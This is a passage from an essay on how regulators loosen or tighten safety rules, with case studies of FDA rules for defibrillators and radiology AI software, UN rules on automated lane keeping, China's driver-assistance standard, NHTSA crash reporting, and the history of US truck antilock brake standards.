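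AEDs also show that a product's age is an unreliable guide to whether its risk class should be lowered. By 2015 AEDs had existed for nearly 40 years, well past the 30 years at which Rogers's estimates favour moving a device from Class III to Class II. But age helps only if it brings relevant experience, and many AEDs go unused for almost their whole lives, so a year on sale produces few rescues. Their makers also kept changing parts and suppliers, which made the record of earlier models a weaker guide to new ones.

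### After the order

Makers had warned that the new requirement would raise costs, slow innovation and reduce the supply of lifesaving machines. Because of the risk to supply, the FDA phased the order in. New models needed premarket approval immediately. A company already selling AEDs had 90 days to announce that it would apply and 18 months to file, and could keep selling while the FDA considered its application. Makers of batteries, pads and other essential accessories had five years, so that owners could keep older machines working.

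The order did not shut established or new products out of the market. Defibtech, which had sold AEDs in the United States since 2003, received approval on 1 February 2018, according to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018). FDA's *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)* also lists a new product, a system from Avive Solutions approved in October 2022. But we can't tell from these approvals how many machines people bought, what they paid or which models companies abandoned because an application cost too much.

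It is also hard to tell whether AEDs became more reliable. Safety+Health reported that William Maisel, then head of device evaluation at the FDA, said the change would "go a long way toward correcting long-standing problems". Later counts of reports and recalls cannot show whether reliability improved unless the FDA also knows how many AEDs are in service.

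## Software that reads medical images: eased once, then refused

Radiologists have had software to help them search X-rays and scans since the late 1990s. In 2020 the FDA moved one kind of this software from Class III, the highest-risk class, to Class II, so makers no longer needed premarket approval. In April 2026 the agency refused to let experienced makers sell new products without any review. A clean safety record supported the 2020 change, and much of the argument since has been about how little such a record shows about whether this kind of software is safe.

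### Detection, diagnosis and triage

Computer-aided detection software marks places on an image that may be abnormal, such as a small dense area on a mammogram, so that the radiologist takes another look. It does not diagnose them. Computer-aided diagnosis software scores a suspicious spot that the radiologist has picked out, for example by how likely it is to be cancer. Triage software moves scans that look urgent up the radiologist's worklist. Some products combine detection and diagnosis.

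These products can harm patients in different ways. If detection software misses a tumour, the radiologist may miss it too, and a false mark can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. A diagnostic score that is too low may lead a doctor to skip a biopsy the patient needs. A triage error can harm a patient by delaying the reading of an urgent scan, even if the radiologist eventually reads it correctly.

### From approval to clearance

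In June 1998, the FDA approved R2 Technology's ImageChecker, the first of the detection products it later reclassified. ImageChecker had automatically gone into Class III because it was a new type of device. By the time the FDA proposed reclassifying these products in *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2018), eleven had received premarket approval, for mammograms, ultrasound, and chest and dental X-rays. Meanwhile, the FDA had put detection software for CT scans of the lungs and colon in Class II, so makers of fairly similar tools faced very different requirements.

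Moving the software to a lower class took almost twelve years from the first expert panel. In 2008 and 2009, panels discussed how to test the software, and the FDA published guidance on testing in 2012. A later review of Class III devices identified the software as a candidate for a lower class. The FDA proposed the change in June 2018, received two comments and issued the final order in January 2020.

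The FDA cited its experience of reviewing the products, the panels' discussions and the safety record. The Class III products had three recalls and one report of a device problem. In the most recent ten years they had no reports and one recall, because a company had distributed software without approval. The Class II detection software had no recalls. The FDA concluded that the two groups had similar safety profiles and should face similar controls.

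This record is weaker evidence than it looks. Somebody usually notices when a pacemaker stops, but if software fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist also misses it, the cancer may not be found until a year or more later. Even then, nobody may think to report the software. The regulator may hear of so few failures that even twenty years with almost no reports would hardly limit how high the true failure rate could be.

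But the FDA would still review each new product, so it did not have to rely on reports to catch bad ones. Its final order, *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), requires makers to obtain 510(k) clearance and meet new special controls. They must describe the algorithm and its limitations, specify their tests in advance and show that the software improves radiologists' performance on the intended patients. The test images must include enough cases from important groups, such as patients with other diseases or images taken in different ways, to measure performance in each. The label must summarise the results, describe the training users need and warn of situations in which the software may fail.

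Makers can show the improvement with a reader study, in which several radiologists read the same images with and without the software. The radiology news site AuntMinnie gives an example, a mammogram that three years of follow-up had confirmed as normal. Six of ten readers wrongly marked something as suspicious without the AI, and two did with it. The AI itself put three false prompts on the images, with suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. A test of the software alone would have counted those prompts as errors and would not have measured the benefit to the readers.

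Under the special controls, makers therefore still had to address the main clinical question, whether radiologists do better with the software. But the evidence could become easier to produce. In the proposal, the FDA accepted that a maker whose product worked differently from an older one might only need to compare the two on the same set of images.

One commenter wanted manufacturers to collect data after sale as well. The FDA declined to require this because it had never required such studies for these products in nearly 20 years and had seen no sign that it should. This reasoning is partly circular, since the FDA had not required the studies most likely to reveal a problem. The refusal also meant that the new rules would produce little systematic field evidence for later decisions, although the FDA kept its general power to order surveillance.

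### An exemption based on counting reports

A year later the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), tried to remove the review altogether. In spring 2020 the FDA had waived parts of the 510(k) process for many devices to help hospitals through the COVID-19 pandemic. The president then ordered agencies to consider which of their pandemic waivers would help the economy if made permanent. On 15 January 2021, five days before the administration left office, HHS published *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency*, which proposed to exempt 83 types of Class II device and one unclassified type from 510(k) review, including detection, diagnosis and triage software.

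HHS had searched the FDA's MAUDE database for about ten years of reports on each type. It found no reports for seven types of detection, diagnosis and triage software, and one report of a malfunction for the type the FDA had just moved to Class II. It put the cost of preparing a 510(k) at $100,000 to $4 million, and argued that such costs were unjustified barriers to new firms if the review did not make patients safer.

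Radiologists' societies opposed the plan, and the next administration withdrew it in April 2021. In the withdrawal notice, HHS and FDA's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021), officials wrote that they had found no evidence that HHS had consulted or even told the FDA beforehand. They objected mainly to the reliance on report counts, which miss unreported problems and ignore how many devices are in use. A wrong reading can lead to a wrong treatment without anyone filing a report. HHS had also justified 50 of the exemptions by a lack of reported deaths, though one of those device types had 52 injury reports.

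The FDA's 2020 decision had relied on the same kind of count, but to justify a smaller change. The agency would still see test results for every new detection product, so an unreliable count could do less damage. Under the HHS plan, nobody outside the company would have had to see test results before sale.

The pandemic months also could not show how unreviewed products would perform, because the waiver for imaging devices, as AuntMinnie described it, covered modifications to equipment that the FDA had already cleared. The data HHS cited could not show that the risks were under control, and the review had started with an order about economic recovery. The proposal was therefore closer to pressure-driven loosening than to evidence-based loosening.

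### The case for trusting a proven maker

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which sells radiology AI in more than 40 countries, petitioned the FDA for a narrower exemption. The petition covered six product codes for detection, diagnosis and triage software, all on the 2021 list. Under the proposal, a maker that already held one 510(k) clearance could launch further products without seeking another. A triage clearance would count only towards more triage software, while a clearance for detection, diagnosis or both would count towards any of those.

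Makers would still have had to meet the special controls, including the performance tests, but the FDA would no longer have checked the results before sale. The exemption could also have given makers more leeway in choosing test methods, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

Harrison.ai offered postmarket controls in return. According to a summary by the American College of Radiology (2026), makers would have had to monitor performance after sale and make the AI's results exportable. They could have sold the software only to sites that trained staff to use it and whose main users could interpret the images without it.

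The company's best argument is that review can also lead to missed diagnoses. Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* (2026) cites a projected American shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, and an estimate that AI helps with only about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks. Some products used abroad look for more than 100 findings on a chest X-ray. According to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the petition argued that makers often seek US clearance for only a few narrow tasks because the process is so burdensome. Harrison.ai itself had nine clearances covering 13 findings. If a patient in a rural hospital waits hours at night for a radiologist to read an X-ray, a good tool that the FDA has not cleared cannot help.

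This is a serious argument, and the FDA can easily undervalue it for the reasons the ratchet theory gives. But the figures come from a company that would have gained from the exemption, and they don't show how many diagnoses American patients miss because of the review. A longer list of findings is also useful only if the software detects them accurately.

### The FDA's answers

By law, an exemption petition counts as granted if the FDA does not respond within 180 days, so the agency had until about 20 April 2026 to refuse this one.

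In its notice of the petition, the FDA (2025) listed four factors that it has generally considered since 1998. The device type should have no significant history of misleading claims or inherent risks, and the characteristics it needs to perform safely should be well established. Any change that could affect safety should either be detectable by users before it hurts someone or not materially increase the risk. Changes should also be unlikely to put the device in a different class. The four factors do not include a company's record with other products.

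The FDA refused the exemption petition on 1 April 2026 in a 16-page letter to Rubrum Advising, which had filed it for Harrison.ai. The letter is in public docket FDA-2025-P-5560. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports the agency's reasoning in detail and notes that most of the more than 45 comments had opposed the exemption.

The FDA rejected the idea that one clearance shows a maker's general competence. A 510(k) clearance doesn't establish that the maker's development methods would suit a different product, or that the maker would use them again. A company moving from one disease to another may need different experts, different images and a different way of establishing the right answer. For the same reason, the FDA did not agree that a clearance for detection software should count towards diagnosis software. Testing whether software finds a lesion differs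 from testing how well it scores a lesion the user has already found.

The RSNA (2026), a society of more than 52,000 radiologists and other imaging professionals, had likewise written that good performance on mammograms does not guarantee good performance on lung nodules. The images and the patients are different. Even within one field, software that works in one hospital may do much worse in another.

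The FDA also reported that, over several years, it had put on hold its review of every product it eventually cleared under one detection or diagnosis code. The reasons in each case included problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the makers already had an authorisation for similar software.

Harrison.ai takes the same figure as a sign that the FDA's expectations need a closer look, since the standard may be at fault if even experienced companies always fall short. Choosing between the two readings requires knowing what happened during the holds. The reviews were useful if companies corrected real weaknesses, but Harrison.ai has a point if they mostly sent more paperwork about unchanged software. Neither Carey's report nor the company's response gives that breakdown. The figure still undermines the petition, because these makers had evidently not learned from an earlier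 clearance how to produce tests the FDA would accept.

It is hard to dispute the FDA's answer to the petition's claim that radiologists could readily detect harmful changes by looking at the images themselves. A radiologist often doesn't know the patient's true condition when the software gives its result. In breast screening, it frequently takes a biopsy to find out whether a suspicious area is cancer, so a user cannot tell a correct alarm from a false one in time to spare the patient the procedure.

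Monitoring after sale could in principle reveal such errors by comparing many results with later diagnoses. The FDA objected that each maker would judge its own product's risk and choose a monitoring plan to match, and that the agency would have no mechanism to evaluate the plan. The RSNA thought existing systems for monitoring AI were too undeveloped to replace review. Members of the American College of Radiology worried that hospitals and clinics would have to check the products, work for which they receive no dedicated payment. If the FDA granted the exemption, the College wanted makers to join an independent national registry that would compare performance across sites.

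The FDA refused the petition under an administration that favoured deregulation, so political pressure does not explain the refusal well. The petition had even presented its proposal as building on one from the first Trump administration, and as fitting a "try-first" culture for AI in American industry. The agency was not closed to new products either, since it had cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k) in 2025.

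### Approving changes in advance

The FDA suggested that makers could achieve some of what Harrison.ai wanted through predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, a maker describes the updates it expects to make to its software and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can then carry out those updates without a new submission each time.

Suppose a company expects to retrain its software on images from a new model of scanner. Its plan could specify which images it will use for testing and how accurate the new version has to be. If the retrained version passes, the company can release it under the plan without further review. If the version fails, or the company wants to make a change the plan does not cover, it cannot use the plan to skip review.

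This loosens the requirement for each update but keeps an outside check on the method. It also addresses a problem the FDA raised about defibrillators, whose makers had changed parts without telling the agency. With a plan, the FDA knows in advance what kinds of changes to expect.

The RSNA saw promise in the plans but complained that they were voluntary and that companies used them inconsistently. It wanted the FDA to make them mandatory and to let radiologists, as well as companies, report problems directly. A hospital may run AI tools from several companies at once, and no single company can see how the tools affect one another.

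The plans leave Harrison.ai's main obstacle in place, which is the evidence needed to get a product covering many findings onto the market at all. After the refusal, the company backed proposals from the public comments to change what evidence is required, including accepting tests of the software alone in place of reader studies and giving more weight to data from other countries. Unlike the petition, which had asked the FDA to drop its own check but keep the required tests, these proposals would make the tests cheaper and leave the check in place.

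The College was open to part of this. It suggested that if only people qualified to read the images themselves are allowed to use the software, there may be less need to prove that it improves their reading. That is debatable, because even an expert can trust a wrong result too much, and testing the software alone would not show whether this happens.

### Decision-support software eased without a petition

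Three months before the refusal, the FDA had loosened requirements for another kind of medical software, clinical decision support, by a much quicker route. This software gives doctors recommendations about a patient, for example by combining test results into a risk score. In 2016 Congress excluded some of it from the legal definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or certain other signals. It must also work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions and explain its recommendations well enough that the professional does not rely mainly on the software.

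On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued a new version of its 2022 guidance on these conditions. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the two versions. The FDA now takes a broader view of what counts as medical information and recommends less detailed explanations of how the software works. It changed the scope of the rules by interpreting the same statute differently.

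The FDA used enforcement discretion for software that still falls outside the exemption, so the software remains a medical device in law, but the agency does not intend to enforce the requirements. The 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new policy, such software qualifies for enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

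The FDA takes the same approach to some risk scores. A program that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can go on sale without review, but one that predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours still needs it. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA does not make clear at what point between those two cases review becomes necessary.

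The FDA did not ask for public comment first. Gonzalez and Newberger, who write about FDA law, call that unusual for changes of this size. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said in a video that the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". He cited no new safety data in stating that aim, and Gonzalez and Newberger mention none in their detailed comparison. They agree that the FDA had sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but warn that risk scores and suggested diagnoses could endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. Going by the reasons given in public, this was pressure-driven loosening, though the FDA's reviewers may have had relevant experience that the agency did not describe publicly.

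On 29 January, FDA replaced the 6 January document with a further version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Image-reading software benefited from neither the reinterpretation nor the discretion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that even a documentation tool can benefit from the new policy only if it does not analyse the underlying image.

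The legal route therefore explains much of the difference in outcome between the two kinds of software. Congress had excluded image analysis from the exemption, so Harrison.ai had to use a procedure that required public notice, a comment period and a finding that review was unnecessary. The FDA could ease the rules for heart-risk scores with a guidance document and no such finding. That relief is also less secure, because the agency can withdraw its enforcement discretion.

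## Automated lane keeping: a speed limit raised in two years

An automated lane-keeping system drives a car along a motorway while the person behind the wheel does something else. In June 2020 the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first binding international regulation for such systems and capped them at 60 km/h, which in practice limited them to traffic jams. Two years later it raised the cap to 130 km/h and let the systems change lanes. Very few cars with such a system were in use during those two years, so the forum did not have the kind of long service record that the FDA eventually relied on for spinal screws.

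### What the system does, and who is driving

Engineers sort driving automation into levels. At Level 2, usually called driver assistance, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver only has to be ready to take over when prompted. Automated lane keeping is Level 3. Germany opened its traffic law to such systems in 2017, and drivers there can read, shop online or stream videos while the system drives, according to Mercedes-Benz (2021).

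*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), as amended, restricts the system to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical separation between the two directions of traffic. When the system meets something it can't handle, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it issues a "transition demand" for the driver to take over, and any film on the car's display stops. If the driver doesn't respond, the system performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which usually stops the car. The driver can override the system at any time.

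While the system is on, it must handle every situation, including its own failures, and must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. In the technical sense, the system is driving. But the regulation leaves the human driver's legal duties to national traffic law, so who has to pay after a crash can depend on the country.

### How a car gets approval

Regulation 157 works through type approval, a form of premarket review in which an authority approves a design once and the maker builds many copies of it. The maker submits a representative car and documents describing the system. A testing body, the technical service, examines how the maker has dealt with possible failures and tests the car on a track and on public roads. If the car meets the requirements, the authority must approve it. Countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals, and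 the United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom.

Some of the requirements are very exact. One covers a slower vehicle that cuts in front of the car. The system must avoid a collision if, at the moment the other vehicle intrudes into the lane, the time left before impact is more than

*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the difference between the two speeds in metres per second. This is the time margin that a car needs if it waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². Suppose the car is travelling at 130 km/h and a lorry pulls in at a steady 80 km/h. The difference is 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, so the limit is about 1.5 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 21 metres. If the lorry pulls in further ahead than that, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the car has to avoid it. If the gap is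 smaller, the system must still try to reduce the danger and may not simply switch itself off, but a collision doesn't breach this requirement.

A rule like this gives testers a clear pass mark, but it can't show how often lorries will cut in at 15 metres or how often the sensors will fail to detect one.

### Germany's early proposal

Germany proposed the higher speed in September 2020, three months after the forum adopted the regulation and four months before it took effect on 22 January 2021. A second German proposal covered lane changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, reproduces the reports of the working party that discussed both proposals. Eleven delegations were broadly supportive, including France, Italy, China, the United Kingdom and the European Commission.

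Switzerland, which was revising its own traffic rules on the basis of 60 km/h, opposed the increase and called a change at that point counterproductive. Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposals either, and referred the others to the framework document that set the group's priorities for automated vehicles. In the reports, these objections were mostly about the order in which work should be done, and nobody is on record as asking to see how the 60 km/h systems performed first.

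The working party set up a special group, which planned to meet monthly and finish by September 2021. Japan now supported the work but thought the timetable ambitious. The American expert thought that emergency lane changes belonged with the speed increase, and that lane changes for convenience belonged with the broader work on automated driving. The French expert noted that the group had not yet discussed tyres. Owners replace them, sometimes with winter tyres, so a car's stopping distance can change after an authority has approved the car.

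The group missed its deadline by some months. The working party agreed a text in May 2022, the forum adopted it in June, and it took effect in January 2023. In the meantime, the forum had extended the regulation from passenger cars to trucks, buses and coaches.

### What makers had to show above 60 km/h

The amendment lets a manufacturer declare a top speed above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, so that it can try to reach the hard shoulder instead of stopping in a live lane. To change lanes, the car needs sensors covering the front, sides and rear, and it must check that the new lane has enough room.

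Seeing behind the car is the difficult part, because a fast car may be beyond the sensors' range. When the system detects nothing behind it, it must assume a car is approaching from just beyond that range, at 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. It may make an ordinary lane change only if that assumed car could stay at least one second's travel behind without braking harder than 3 m/s².

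The car's data storage system must also log when the driver activates the automation and when the system starts a lane change, according to Future Transport News' *UN regulation increases automated driving speed limit to 130km/h*. The working party agreed in September 2022 that the main purpose of such storage was to monitor overall safety and identify when the system was in control, and that liability was a secondary use. These logs could give regulators field evidence for later decisions, but they are of little use until someone collects them from many cars and compares them.

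At higher speeds, however, some of the performance requirements are less definite:

| Situation | Up to 60 km/h | Above 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the vehicle in front | Fixed minimum, 26.7 m for a car at 60 km/h | Whatever national traffic rules require |
| Stationary vehicle in the lane | Stop in time | Stop in time |
| Pedestrian crossing slowly in plain view | Avoid a collision | Use strategies that make a collision less likely |
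| Lane change during a minimum risk manoeuvre | Optional | The system must be capable of it |

The pedestrian row reflects how stopping distance grows with speed. A car braking at 5 m/s² needs about 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 130 metres from 130 km/h, not counting any delay before it brakes. Pedestrians should not be on these roads, but some are, for instance after a breakdown. The requirement to protect them is weaker at the highest speeds, where a collision is most likely to kill them.

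In terms of the four kinds of change, the amendment widened the range of products that an authority could approve, and it raised the standard in some respects and lowered it in others. It loosened the rules in that previously banned systems could now go on sale, but their makers had to provide more evidence than the makers of slower systems.

### How many cars were in use

When Germany made its proposal, no car had approval under Regulation 157 because the regulation was not yet in force. Japan had made Level 3 driving legal in April 2020, and Honda launched a car with a traffic-jam system there in March 2021, in a run of 100. According to IoT M2M Council's *Honda launches level-3 self-driving car*, customers could get one only on a three-year lease. Germany's motor transport authority gave Mercedes-Benz the first approval under Regulation 157 on 9 December 2021. By then the special group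 had been working on the higher speed for most of a year.

Driving Vision News, a trade newsletter, reported in 2022 that the amendment built on "the experience in various countries" since June 2020. Test programmes and the first approval had provided some experience, but it could not have included much ordinary driving by customers, and none of that driving under Regulation 157 could have been above 60 km/h.

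### What field evidence would have taken

The rule of three shows how far the record was from proving safety. Suppose human drivers on a good European motorway network cause about two deaths per billion kilometres, a round figure of roughly the right size. Counting each kilometre as one trial and setting the rule's upper limit, 3/*n*, equal to that rate gives

*n* = 3 ÷ (2/1,000,000,000) = 1.5 billion kilometres

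without a single death.

Honda's 100 cars would have needed 1,500 years to cover that distance if each had driven 10,000 km a year with the system on. Even that is a high estimate for a system used in traffic jams. Honda's development programme included 1.3 million km of motorway testing. With no deaths, this much testing puts the upper limit on the death rate at about 2,300 per billion kilometres, more than a thousand times the human figure. Honda also ran about 10 million simulations, which can cover dangerous situations that rarely occur on the road. But simulations depend on the engineers' model of traffic, and they are likely to miss situations nobody thought to include.

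Even under very generous assumptions, Mercedes could have provided little evidence of safety by the vote in June 2022. Had the company put 10,000 cars on the road the day after its approval, each covering 1,000 km a month under automation, they would have driven about 60 million km by then. Even with no deaths, that would only have shown that the death rate was below 50 per billion kilometres, 25 times the human figure. The cars would also have been driving at 60 km/h or less, which would have provided little evidence of how their sensors and brakes would perform at 130 km/h.

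The target of 1.5 billion km is also harder to meet than it sounds. A system exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance, and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. A system ten times safer would still have about a 26% chance of causing at least one, so a regulator who insisted on no deaths could easily reject a system that saves lives.

A regulator could instead compare more common events, such as injuries. If injuries are fifty times as frequent as deaths, the comparison needs about 30 million km, which a modest fleet could cover in a year or two. But a system may be very good at preventing ordinary collisions and still fail in a rare way that kills, for example by not recognising an overturned lorry while driving at full speed.

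A more basic problem with waiting for field evidence is that customers cannot produce any at 130 km/h while the rules forbid automated driving at that speed. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from tests, or from a gradual expansion in which each stage produces data for the next. The forum could have raised the limit to 80 and then 100 km/h, or approved a limited number of fast cars and required regular reports on them. It instead raised the limit from 60 to 130 km/h in one amendment, although each maker still had to justify its own top speed based on its sensors' forward range.

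### A plan without a condition

The decision to raise the limit therefore rested mainly on tests and on an expectation that the first limit would be temporary. The regulation's introduction describes the regulation as the "first regulatory step" for automated driving and says that the original text limited the speed to 60 km/h "in a first step". It doesn't specify how many kilometres the systems should drive, or what crash rate they should achieve, before the second step. The delegates seem to have judged that the higher speed would be safe enough if manufacturers met stricter technical requirements.

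That is a defensible judgment, but it isn't evidence-based loosening, because no new data had shown the risk to be under control. There isn't a good case for calling it pressure-driven either, although commercial interest is an obvious suspicion because Germany made the proposal and a German company got the first approval. The session reports contain no commercial argument, and the delegates spent well over a year on following distances, wrong-way drivers and worn brakes, which would be unlikely if they had only wanted to help the industry.

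The forum has since tightened one part of the amendment. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), which also tracks later changes, the forum voted 37 to 0 in June 2025 to allow ordinary lane changes only where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle. Buses and heavy trucks may change lanes this way only where the new lane has a speed limit for all vehicles. The forum may have made the change because the earlier rule assumed a car travelling at no more than 160 km/h, and some cars on Germany's unrestricted motorways go faster.

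### From pass marks to safety cases

On 24 June 2026, exactly six years after Regulation 157, the forum adopted rules for automated driving in general, including cars with no human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Its maker must have an audited process for managing safety throughout the system's life, and must show through simulation, track tests and road trials that the system poses no unreasonable risk. After sale, the maker must monitor and report on the vehicles' performance.

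The new rules rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on the maker's safety management, its monitoring and its "safety case", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a particular use. This approach makes sense for a system that must cope with a whole city, because nobody can write a formula for every situation as Regulation 157 does for a lorry cutting in. The approach also gives the maker more control over what counts as proof. Much will depend on whether the auditors are skilled enough to find the flaws in an argument the maker's engineers wrote.

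The duty to monitor and report is probably the biggest improvement on the 2022 amendment, since it should provide the field evidence missing then. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, describes the rules as the start of a framework that will need refining, not as "definitive validation" of the technology.

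There are two sets of rules because countries certify cars differently. The UN regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185, is for countries that use type approval, where an authority must approve a vehicle before it is sold. A parallel global technical regulation is for countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, which would be unusually quick, since Regulation 157 took seven months.

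Regulation 157 remains in place alongside the new rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal to exempt from it any lane-keeping system already approved under the broader regulation, so manufacturers would not have to get the same function approved twice. The working party sent the proposal to the June 2026 session.

### China's driver-assistance standard

Level 2 systems are far more common than Level 3, but rules for them came later. The UN forum issued Regulation 171, on driver assistance, in March 2024 and revised it a year later. The regulation covers how the system behaves, how it communicates with the driver and how it responds to failures, along with testing and monitoring of cars in use.

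Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that the standard takes effect on 1 January 2027. Until now China had only recommended standards for single-lane and multi-lane systems. The new standard sets requirements for the system's functions, data recording and communication with the driver, and for the instructions and training that users receive. Xinhua also reports that 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 had combined driver assistance functions, and that more than 30% could follow a navigation route with the driver supervising.

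China's industry ministry started work on the mandatory standard for driver-assistance systems in 2024, according to its announcement, which appears in 东方财富网's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). The work therefore began before 29 March 2025, when a Xiaomi SU7, an electric saloon, hit a barrier on an expressway in Anhui province and three people died. The car's driver-assistance system had been on until shortly before the impact. The crash may have made the final text stricter or brought its release forward, but the ministry doesn't mention it in the announcement and gives the industry's rapid growth as the background.

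The ministry says its standard is more detailed than Regulation 171 on where the system may operate, how it checks that the driver is paying attention and what the maker must tell users. The standard also adds track tests with explicit conditions for passing. China was adding these tests for driver assistance while the UN forum was moving towards safety cases for automated driving. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported that the ministry announced a separate mandatory standard for those systems in August 2026.

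### Fewer crash reports in the United States

The United States has no type approval for any of these systems, so it relies heavily on oversight after sale. Since 2021 NHTSA has required named companies to report crashes that happen while an automated or Level 2 system is on, or within 30 seconds after it disengages. The agency eased this requirement in June 2025. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian. A crash that only results in a car being towed away now counts as serious if the car has an automated system, but not if it has a Level 2 system.

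The agency introduced a $1,000 damage threshold for reporting minor crashes involving automated systems. Below it, a company still has to report a crash if its vehicle hit something or was the only one involved, so the threshold mainly exempts crashes in which another driver hit the automated car. Companies also no longer have to file each month if they have nothing to report.

The reasons for the change were mixed. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) reported that NHTSA's chief counsel presented it as part of making America "a more welcoming environment for the next generation of automotive technology", which sounds like pressure from industrial policy. But NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) also cites the agency's experience of reading thousands of reports, in which those about minor bumps were seldom useful. Because this is evidence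 about which reports help investigators, not about whether the cars have become safer, it supports dropping some paperwork but would not support dropping a safety test.

NHTSA also refused one commenter's request to loosen the order further by ending the collection of Level 2 reports, which it said had informed numerous investigations. It rejected requests to add near misses because of the burden on companies. In May 2026 it said it would keep the order unchanged and planned to make it a permanent rule. By July the administration was also responding to mishaps by working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

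As NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains, companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, which was also true before the 2025 change. Makers of Level 2 cars may not hear about a crash unless the owner tells them. Like the defibrillator reports, the crash reports can point investigators to a defect but cannot give a failure rate.

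## Truck brakes and electric-car batteries: rules that rise with engineering skill

American rules for truck brakes and Chinese rules for electric-car batteries both became stricter largely because engineers had learned how to meet higher standards. The brake rules loosened before they tightened. In the 1970s the US regulator required more than the equipment of the day could reliably deliver, and a court suspended the main requirements until the regulator had better evidence.

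### Locked wheels

When a driver brakes too hard for the road, the wheels can lock, meaning they stop turning and slide. This happens most easily when the truck is empty or the road is slippery. If the front wheels lock, the driver can't steer. If the rear wheels of the tractor (the front unit that pulls the trailer) lock, the tractor can jackknife, swinging round and folding up against the trailer. NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995) estimated that 10% to 15% of crashes involving heavy tractor-trailers included a jackknife or another loss of control under braking.

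In an antilock system, a small computer uses sensors to monitor how fast the wheels are turning. When a wheel is about to lock, the computer eases the brake until the wheel grips again, then restores the pressure.

### Standard 121 and the 1978 ruling

In June 1970 the government proposed requiring heavy trucks with air brakes to stop from 60 mph (97 km/h) within 217 feet, without leaving a 12-foot lane or locking any wheel for more than a moment. The rule, Standard 121, took effect for trucks in March 1975. NHTSA maintained that the rule did not require antilock brakes, but most manufacturers said they could not comply without them.

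They also had to fit much stronger front brakes. These shorten the stopping distance when the antilock system works, but if it fails, they can lock the front wheels or pull the truck to one side, so a new truck with this fault could be more dangerous than an old one.

Faults in the antilock systems were common. Radio interference could disable the system and make the brakes fail without warning. Some drivers disconnected warning lights that would not stop flashing, and the bus company Greyhound disconnected the antilock system when its new buses arrived. A freight company's spot check found that 65% of the antilock devices on its new trailers malfunctioned, and General Motors found that 59% of the devices it checked were not working, though both samples were small.

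The truck maker PACCAR, the American Trucking Associations and a group representing firms that finish specialised trucks all sued. In *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (Ely, 1978), the appeals court accepted that trucks needed better brakes and that NHTSA's goals were reasonable. But the law required a standard to be "practicable", which Congress had taken to include both the technological ability to meet it and the cost. The court found that the brake standard was "neither reasonable nor practicable at the time it was put into effect".

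NHTSA's weak evidence mattered as much as the faults. In 1974 the agency had cited millions of miles of antilock operation with no accident attributed to the device. But the problems appeared with use, and truck owners did not always report them. The agency's lawyers admitted that it had done no compliance testing in the year after the rule took effect. Ely held that a regulator must establish, with reasonable probability, that its rules do not make the roads more dangerous. NHTSA could bring the requirement back once it had convincing data on antilock trucks in actual use.

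The court struck down the 60 mph stopping distances and, with them, the ban on locked wheels. Levin (1978), in *FMVSS INTERPRETATION*, a letter from NHTSA to a trailer maker, explained that the ruling had not invalidated the standard as a whole. The limits before and after the ruling show how long the engineering took to catch up:

| Date | Longest stop allowed from 60 mph |
|---|---|
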